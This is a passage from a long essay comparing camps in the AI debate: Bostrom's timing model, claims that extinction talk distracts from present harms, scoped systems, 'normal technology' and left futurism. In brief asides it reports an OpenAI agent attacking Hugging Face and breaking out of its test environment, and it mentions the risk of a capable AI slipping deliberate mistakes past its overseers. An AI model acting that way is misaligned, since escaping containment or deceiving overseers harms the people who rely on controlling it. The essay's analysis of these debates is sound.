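Longtermists can reasonably reply to Thorstad that nobody knows whether the risk will fall. If there is a 1% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then drop to one in a million per century, then on Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth about 160 centuries, even if the future were worthless in the other 99% of cases. Greaves and MacAskill likewise argue that the largest scenario anyone takes seriously tends to dominate the average. But nearly all the value then comes from a scenario that the person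 making the calculation considers very unlikely, which raises the worry about fanaticism again.

### A case for haste that ignores future generations

People can also favor building superintelligence soon without caring about the far future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

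He takes the average person to have 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would become about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone. People can then expect longer lives from a launch than from never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence is assumed to improve people's lives. If it added only 20 years to them, the threshold would fall to 33%. With the 150-year lifespan Amodei suggests, the average person would have about 120 years left to live, and the threshold would be 67%.

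Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In his simplest model, 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years. Early on, a year of research removes about five percentage points of risk, which outweighs the deaths during that year. After nine years, another year would remove less than two points, which no longer outweighs the deaths. The risk at launch would still be 19%.

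Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. He gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young and will die much later. With realistic death rates in the same model, it would be best to wait until the risk was between 5% and 10%, which would take closer to twenty years. This weakens his conclusion that delays should usually be short.

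In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which account for impatience, better lives after AGI and reluctance to gamble, the best choice is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should usually want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so interests differ even among people alive now. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programs or become a permanent ban, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

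The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that readers will notice this disclaimer. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and assumes that people mainly want as much good life as possible for themselves. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would find it mad to accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is appalled that some versions of the model support an immediate launch even with a 95% risk, and he fears that policymakers will take them literally.

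In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he doesn't endorse this point of view all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament, so it is worth knowing what it implies. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but in his preface to the online version he admits that he may never write the companion analysis that includes future generations. If he doesn't, readers will have a detailed calculation for only one of the moral views.

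That companion analysis would probably favor much more caution. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. People who care least about the far future may therefore be the most eager to risk everyone's lives. Andreessen, for instance, wants to accelerate AI partly to save people who are dying now.

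Caution could also sacrifice people alive now. If superintelligence would cure aging, delaying it by a century to make it safer would deprive nearly everyone alive today of the chance of a much longer life, as would Torres's permanent ban. Torres has also proposed slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and other people who need medical technology to survive. Torres could answer that the cures are speculative and the danger is not, but that is a disagreement about what AI will do, and it doesn't show that Torres's policy would harm no one.

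Whichever policy is adopted, some people who did not choose it will be harmed by it. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery is misleading here because a patient with heart disease can weigh the odds and refuse the operation, whereas nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence. Even if a majority agreed to it, they would be risking the lives of everyone who had voted against it and of children too young to vote.

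## Does talk of utopia and extinction crowd out present harms?

AI already harms people who never agreed to take a risk with it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters after facial recognition software misidentified him. In Chicago, 65-year-old Michael Williams spent nearly a year in jail because of an alert from a gunshot detection system. The software had first classified the sound as a firecracker, but an employee relabeled it as a gunshot. The Chicago Crusader's October 2026 editorial *Outlaw AI’s 'Jim Code' Now* recounts both cases.

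Many critics of the AI industry claim that present harms get less attention because people are talking about utopia or extinction. This is a causal claim, separate from the moral question of how much future people should count. It is true only if less talk of utopia and extinction would bring present harms more public concern, news coverage, money, legislation or researchers' time. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

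### The claim in autumn 2026

In early September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the debate that followed as frenzied and reports that many informed people consider such warnings a distraction. One of them, Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, argues that if governments regulate "a future fantasy", they will lose sight of who has power now and give up the hard work of governing the technology they already have.

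The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) blames companies for stressing both AI's power to transform society and its "world-ending potential" while existing systems worsen inequality. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton says that stories about rogue AI draw attention away from the company that built it. They also make AI sound extremely powerful, which helps companies that need investors.

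The complaint goes back to at least 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument into steps and doubt several of them. One is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for earlier years, since Altman credits Yudkowsky with an important role in the decision to start OpenAI. Even so, more investment in AI doesn't have to mean less attention to its harms. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract people from present harms.

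### What people worry about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

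Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

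The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
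| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.)

Only the 0.42-point drop in the second study supports the distraction claim, and it falls just short of significance after the correction. The third study was larger and found a slight rise. Its reported p-value implies that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least among Americans like those in the sample. In the first study, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which suggests a small effect in the opposite direction. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

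In these experiments, the headlines about benefits come closest to a promise of abundance. But the article concentrates on the existential headlines and doesn't report how much the benefit headlines changed people's concern about immediate harms. The evidence that people aren't distracted from present harms therefore covers only talk of extinction. Unlike a warning, which gives people a reason to regulate AI, a promise of cures gives them a reason to put up with its faults, so talk of utopia might have a different effect.

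The experiments also can't show what readers fail to learn when an editor replaces a story about facial recognition with one about superintelligence. The control group read nothing, so the comparison tests only whether news about extinction reduces concern that people already have. Participants also rated each risk separately and could rate them all highly, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

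Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention well in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on them have not led to lasting public action, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But their paper predates Coxon's resignation, and warnings from people who build the systems may have more effect than the 2024 headlines did.

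### Who decides what counts as serious

Critics can accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's results and still argue that ordinary people's worries were never the main problem. A few editors, foundation officers, senior scientists and legislators decide which problems get money and time, and young researchers choose careers accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from treating chatbots as if they were human, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint, reported in Prospect, about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People in the industry are believed too readily when they predict doom, while their critics are ignored or labeled skeptics.

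Gebru has described this from inside the field. At the Truthdig event in 2023, she recalled someone telling her more than ten years earlier about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel had called AI the most important thing to work on. She thought this was ridiculous, but people with such views were then on the fringe and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were "at the forefront of all of the funding", and she felt that they were "actually preventing me from doing my job". By her account, when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns over language models, he said they were minuscule compared to his. Gebru also told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she had asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and that he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

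Musk's answer shows how the idea can affect institutions. A donor who cares above all about whether a danger could kill everyone will never prioritize fixing a biased hiring program, however many people it harms. Hinton's remark could have a similar effect on research, since a junior researcher who hears someone as famous as him call a topic minuscule may well choose another one.

But much of Gebru's testimony about money concerns investment in companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That supports the view that the promise of AGI led the field to try to build it, though it doesn't show that money for AI safety grants was diverted from work on bias. Her own institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, which have continued to fund work on AI's social effects.

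### Papers and grants

Concern about catastrophe does not appear to have taken over AI research, since major conferences have published about as many papers on AI ethics, the field that studies bias, accountability and other present harms, as on AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched about 102,000 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as a mixture, together about 6% of the total.

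This is fairly good evidence that safety research has not driven ethics out of the main conferences. Safety research isn't the main reason the other 94% of papers are not about ethics, though it could still have slowed the growth of ethics. The count also leaves out company reports and papers that never went to a conference, and its safety category includes work on making systems robust, much of which has nothing to do with extinction.

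Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They take this as evidence of a deep schism, though about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. They measured co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisier sign of engagement, so safety and ethics researchers may read each other's work more than the figure suggests. The separation makes it harder for either side to learn from the other, but it doesn't show that one is taking the other's resources.

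Recent philanthropic commitments don't fit a simple story of crowding out either. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, lists $500 million from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, and $40 million from a single Open Philanthropy call for safety research in 2025. The coalition plans to spend its money over five years, or about $100 million a year. The grant-search company Granted puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $46–50 million a year and calls it by far the largest funder in that field.

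These figures are rough. The coalition's priorities include security as well as work and democracy. Each foundation will make its own grants alongside a pooled fund, and some might have funded similar projects anyway. The estimate for Open Philanthropy may be out of date, and it omits other safety donors and AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Still, it is hard to argue that foundations have abandoned present harms.

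The balance could change quickly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web. Many of the new donors will have made their money at companies whose founders worry about catastrophe. Even a small part of $40 billion would far exceed both fields' present budgets, so these donors' views would matter much more than they do now. The Next Web adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies would increasingly depend on how much those companies are worth.

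### What legislators have done

Two Illinois laws partly support the critics. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law in the US to require independent audits of AI. The Chicago Crusader complains that the audits don't begin until 2028 and will examine only "whether the machines might end the world". Another law, HB 3773, bans biased hiring software, but the newspaper objects that employers merely have to tell people they are using AI. The state therefore chose stronger enforcement for catastrophic risks, though it had addressed present harms two years earlier by passing the hiring law.

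The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses present harms by banning some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and setting requirements for hiring software. It also makes developers of the most powerful general models assess large-scale risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for hiring and other high-risk uses by up to sixteen months. Its main reasons were late technical standards and the cost to businesses, and fear of superintelligence had little to do with the proposal.

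Distraction explains even less about the US Congress. If talk of catastrophe had crowded out everything else, Congress should have passed laws about catastrophe. Yet in September JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said that there was no comprehensive federal AI regulation and that all existing protections were voluntary (Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*). The journalist Eric Michael Garcia complained of "almost zero hearings" on national security, privacy or employment. Resistance to regulation holds back laws on both catastrophe and present harms. It can also undo state laws. In *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026), civil rights advocates said that new federal policies could hinder states' efforts against discriminatory AI.

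Gebru sees the executives' warnings as part of this resistance. At the end of September, President Trump and AI company leaders signed a set of voluntary safety standards. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru says these leaders market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. This version of the charge is more convincing than the idea that legislators can worry about only so much. A voluntary agreement about future dangers can make a government look active while nobody sues a company over a faulty product. But the agreement would also disappoint Coxon, since it doesn't bind anyone to prevent the dangers he fears.

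### Can attention grow?

People who worry about extinction often reply that attention to AI isn't fixed. A frightening story may lead people to ask what else the technology is doing, and the first of Hoes and Gilardi's studies offers faint evidence of this. Something similar happened after Coxon resigned. NPR invited Dekeyser to discuss the resignation, and he spent part of the time on data centers, water supplies and electricity bills. The Chicago Crusader began its editorial with Coxon's warning, agreed with him and with the senators and representatives who want to ban superintelligence, and then turned to mortgages and policing. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues from the left that unions and government regulation should confront AI's dangers together, without dismissing the alarm as hype.

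These few examples don't show that coverage of present harms rose overall. Someone could test this by counting stories about wrongful arrests, biased software and data workers before and after Coxon's resignation, and comparing the counts with those for the same months of 2025. Congressional hearings would be worth counting separately, because the audience for AI news can grow much faster than the number of hearings a committee can hold. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the autumn on superintelligence has to postpone discussing hiring software, while newspapers can cover both on the same day.

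Talk of national security may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Gebru told CNN that focusing on national security and rivalry with other countries also pushes discrimination and concentrated power into the background, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. If she is right, then even if every AI safety advocate stopped talking about extinction, the attention might only shift to rivalry with China.

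## What would each side have the field work on?

Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop pursuing AGI and instead build *scoped systems*, meaning AI systems for a defined task, which engineers can test against a specification. Other critics accept general models but want governments to prepare for them differently, or want the public to own them. People who think AGI is near want far more work on keeping it under control, while accelerationists want fewer obstacles to building it.

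### Testing a system with one job

A speech recognizer for Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, turns speech into text. Engineers can record the kind of people who will use it, ask fluent speakers to transcribe the recordings, and count the words the system gets wrong. If it does badly with elderly speakers or in noisy rooms, the engineers can improve it or warn customers not to use it in those cases.

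Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Jaiswal reports their claim that the race to build AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, an interview from early 2026, Gebru compares this to designing a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land or by sea.

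Simple statistics support them. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, that bound is about 3 in 10,000. But this holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Engineers can take a fair sample of Māori conversations, but not of everything people will ask a chatbot next year, especially since some will be trying to make it misbehave.

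Gebru's main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. Doctors have used it to take notes on patients, but it sometimes invents text. In one case, the speaker said a man was wearing a necklace, and the transcript had him holding a "terror knife" and killing people. Gebru says older speech recognition systems got words wrong but didn't make up whole passages. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested.

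This example doesn't entirely suit the argument, because Whisper's task is fairly well defined, so Koenecke's team could measure the fault and a hospital could have done so before buying the software. Gebru adds that users don't keep the recordings, so nobody can check a suspicious transcript, but that would be a bad way to use even a narrow transcription system.

Scoped systems also fail. A defined task makes a good test possible, but developers still have to run one. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave many false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the test data it was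 partly "predicting" sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

### How developers test general models

Developers of general models instead test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and hire people to try to provoke dangerous behavior. They also check for particular abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. In an *uplift study*, researchers give a system to some professionals but not to others and compare their work.

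Benchmarks are the least informative of these about practical use. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam. That showed little about whether it could practice law, because the exam mainly tests memory of legal rules, which language models excel at, and hardly tests the judgment needed for a court filing. An uplift study comes closer to testing a specification, because it covers one job that people do.

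These methods can find serious faults without a complete account of what the system is for. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, so testing a general model can be useful. But such tests can't show that the model is safe in the many situations nobody tried. Defining a system's task doesn't guarantee safety either, since the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had a defined task.

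Sometimes people can check a result without testing the system that produced it, as mathematicians could with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They can't check a medical note this way if nobody kept the recording, and checking an agent's answer doesn't control what the agent does while working toward it.

A reasonable compromise would be to specify and test each *use* of a general model. A hospital could use one to draft notes only after testing it on several thousand of its own consultations, and would have to test it again before letting it suggest doses. This would answer much of the engineering argument without getting rid of general models. Gebru would still have separate objections to the data, labor and electricity they take and the power they give a few companies.

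### Many small models

DAIR's *Many models for many people* suggests that small organizations might build scoped systems for communities they know. Te Hiku Media, for example, collects Māori recordings to help revive the language. It refused to license the recordings to an American company because its work has to serve Māori people first.

Such organizations struggle for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their work. When Meta announced a model that translates two hundred languages, including 55 African ones, investors told some small language companies that they might as well close. Customers told other companies to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru proposes that such organizations form a federation to share data and offer customers a single point of access, so that a customer who needs both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages would not have to deal with several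 suppliers.

They could also share computers. DAIR calculates that a $400,000 cluster would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. At those prices it would pay for itself in under three months, not counting electricity and staff. A foundation acting on Gebru's advice could buy several for less than many AI start-ups raise in their first year.

It is less clear how well small models perform. UC Davis School of Law's *CILS Presents Dr. Timnit Gebru, DAIR Founder and Executive Director* advertises work from DAIR in which small models outperform the one-size-fits-all approach. That is plausible for languages with little text online, where careful local data matters most, but it isn't a general rule. Specialized translation programs used to take years to develop, but large language models have made it fairly easy to build a decent one.

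The journalist Karen Hao offers AlphaFold as a more famous example of a scoped system. In a talk reported by MIT News in March 2026, she described it as a small, task-specific model for a problem that suits computers. AlphaFold shows that some of the promised human betterment doesn't require AGI. But it came from DeepMind, whose founders raised money to build AGI, and it was trained on protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining, largely with public funds. Hao's side can reasonably say that public money could have paid for the software too. But it didn't, and a funder who wants more systems like AlphaFold without an AGI company will need a great deal of money.

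Scoped systems probably can't deliver the material abundance Altman imagines, because a collection of separate tools would leave many tasks for people. Gebru might well prefer that outcome, since workers would keep some bargaining power.

### Six ways to choose a bad goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a case against AGI that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. A north-star goal is one that a whole field steers by. The paper has sixteen authors, two of them at Google, and describes six traps that lead researchers to choose goals badly. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse:

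- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
- *Supercharging bad science*: researchers make claims too vague to refute, or present a surprising result as if they had set out to test for it.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat a choice about what is worth having as a technical question.
- *Goal lottery*: a goal becomes popular through luck, money or prestige, without enough scientific or social merit.
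- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for.
- *Normalized exclusion*: experts in other fields, and people who will have to live with the technology, have no say in its goals.

Generality debt is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves when they take shortcuts. It is the most useful idea in the paper because it explains how a flexible tool can make people careless. For example, a company releases a chatbot that can answer almost anything and leaves users to find out what it is good for. Schools and hospitals then have to work out where it is safe, usually after they have started using it. The paper also lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including doing many tasks, handling many kinds of data and coping with unfamiliar situations. A developer who improves a system in one of these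 senses can claim progress in all of them.

The goal lottery is harder to use against AGI. One of the paper's examples is deep learning, which most of the field neglected for decades while companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. That history is a good reason to fund several approaches at once, but it is also a reason not to be confident that any current goal, fashionable or not, will lead nowhere.

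Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. This variety would mean dividing computing power more evenly, with less going to AGI. The paper doesn't explain how to bring this about, and most of that computing power belongs to companies that want AGI. Governments could buy computers for universities, and conference reviewers could insist on clearer claims, but neither can decide how OpenAI uses its data centers.

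One reply is that the field could keep AGI as its goal but define it better. The paper grants that better definitions might avoid some of the traps. But it argues that people value AGI mainly because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that words like "intelligence" will keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have a single goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is admirable but no more specific than AGI, and OpenAI already claims to be pursuing it.

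### Preparing for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of society. New methods have to become products, and people then have to learn to use them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

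Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. They want researchers to spend less time on what models can do in tests and more on what happens when people use them. For instance, very little research shows how criminals use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports. They also want people with opposing views to design studies together.

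In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, through measures such as better defenses against cyberattacks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They reject *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licenses or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard failed.

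In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson, a journalist associated with the abundance movement, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but was more worried than they were about the dangers of AI. He thinks the risks could justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied on 22 May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

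Their main practical point is that restrictions provide only a short delay. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would use those months to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They would also guard against biological attacks by checking orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, which would help even if the attacker had not used AI.

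Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. They admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because if defenders are slow, a few months' delay could help. They do think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

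### Abundance under public ownership

Hughes and Sennesh, who criticize the TESCREAL acronym, propose a program they call left futurism. They keep the hope of abundance, and even of a transformed human body, but reject the idea that billionaires should own the means of achieving them. In their Bungacast discussion, they consider the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. Hughes had given part of an answer in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he argued that democracies should regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everybody.

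Other writers on the left have supplied some of the economics. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, in *Inventing the Future* (2015), demanded full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. Leigh Phillips, who joined the Bungacast discussion, co-wrote *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), which argues that companies like Walmart already plan on the scale of a national economy and that the public could take over such planning. A similar program for AI might include public data centers, public stakes in the leading companies, and a say for workers in what their employers automate.

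Left futurists ask from the start who will own the machines, a question many people in the field leave until after AGI. But settling ownership doesn't solve the technical problems. A publicly owned agent could break out of its test environment as OpenAI's did, and Gebru and Torres would still call it unscoped. Public ownership also helps citizens only while they control the government, and full automation could weaken that control.

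### If AGI is near

Many AI safety advocates think there may be only a few years left to prepare. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI without aligning it.

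This outlook makes alignment and evaluation the most urgent research. If AI surpasses human ability, its overseers may not understand its work well enough to catch a deliberate mistake, just as a client can miss one made by a dishonest accountant. Researchers therefore study how to supervise a more capable system, for example by having other AIs look for faults in its work. Those who expect AGI soon often prefer rough methods they can try now to theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time.

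Many also want slower development. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow powerful narrow systems, general systems at about the human level, and "oracles" that answer questions without acting on their own. Amodei's proposed law is much milder, and Yudkowsky's treaty is much stricter.

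Some people in this camp study what would happen after AGI, including how to share the proceeds, what people might owe to digital minds, and how to keep a small group from seizing power. MacAskill's viatopia belongs here too. Such work assumes that somebody will solve alignment, or at least keep AI under control, so it competes for money with research on alignment and control.

Accelerationists often expect equally powerful AI but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Andreessen wanted large companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could, but without rules that shield them from start-ups. He wanted open-source AI to spread freely, governments to use AI against criminals and terrorists, and American companies to beat China. The research agenda is therefore mostly to build better systems sooner and use them to fix whatever goes wrong.

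### What AI researchers say they want

The best-known recent survey of AI researchers' priorities comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It accompanied a March 2025 report on seventeen topics, led by the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey received answers from 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 53% were from North America.

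*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. This supports the north-star paper less strongly than it appears to, because the wording made the first answer easy to choose. Hardly anyone favors an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and even someone who works on AGI every day could choose that answer.

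On more specific questions, 82% of AAAI's respondents wanted AGI to be publicly owned even if private companies developed it, a position closer to Hughes and Sennesh's than to Andreessen's. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This forecast deserves less weight than their answers about what they want, because researchers have made mistaken forecasts about mathematics.

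The 475 respondents chose to answer, so the results may be less accurate than those from a random sample of AI researchers, which would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Engineers at the leading companies may also think differently from professors. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but respondents were split on whether AI should advance faster or slower. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) draws on discussions with researchers in early 2025, but it presents its authors' ideas, so it can't be used to update these percentages.

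### Strange allies

The table simplifies five positions, each of which has members who would object to parts of it.

| | Building AGI | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Distribution of gains | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | No; build scoped systems | First priority | Companies use it to avoid accountability; Torres also fears superintelligence | Pay for data and labor; fund local organizations | Affected communities and existing regulators |
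| Narayanan and Kapoor | A poor milestone; develop useful applications | More important than AI takeover | Build resilience | Spread access; prevent concentration | Many regulators, companies and users |
| Left futurists | Yes, if democratically controlled | Consequences of private power | Public regulation | Public ownership and universal access | Voters and workers |
| AI safety advocates | Slowly, or not until it is safe | Real but less urgent | First priority | Plan before AGI arrives | Governments, ideally by treaty |
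| Accelerationists | As fast as possible | Better technology will help | Use AI for defense | Markets | Companies and customers |

Gebru and Aguirre would both like more laboratories to build narrow tools. Gebru favors them because engineers can test them and communities can own them, and Aguirre because such tools are unlikely to take over. They would disagree about a general chatbot that only answers questions. Aguirre would allow it, while Gebru asks in *Frugal AI* why anyone needs chatbots at all.

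Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article of November 2025, sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with the *AI 2027* team. The *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly with machines around the Sun, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth. Yet both sides want companies to be more open, independent auditors to examine them, and governments to know what the companies are building. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own or improve itself without anyone watching, and that its useful applications should spread through the economy.

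Gebru wants openness too, but about different things. When someone at the Truthdig event asked what policies to support instead of a pause on AI research, she wanted companies to disclose their training data, use people's work only with permission, and treat the workers who filter violent and disturbing text decently. An auditor who looked only for deception or biological weapons would miss these problems. The Chicago Crusader made this complaint about Illinois's new law. A broader audit could satisfy both sides, though it would cost more and take longer.

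The camps divide differently over open-weight models. Andreessen likes them because they spread technology and weaken regulators' control over it. Narayanan and Kapoor tend to favor them because they increase competition, let outsiders study risks and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Many AI safety advocates oppose releasing the most capable ones, since nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Compromise is difficult because a measure that protects people against one danger may expose them to the other.

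### What depends on timing

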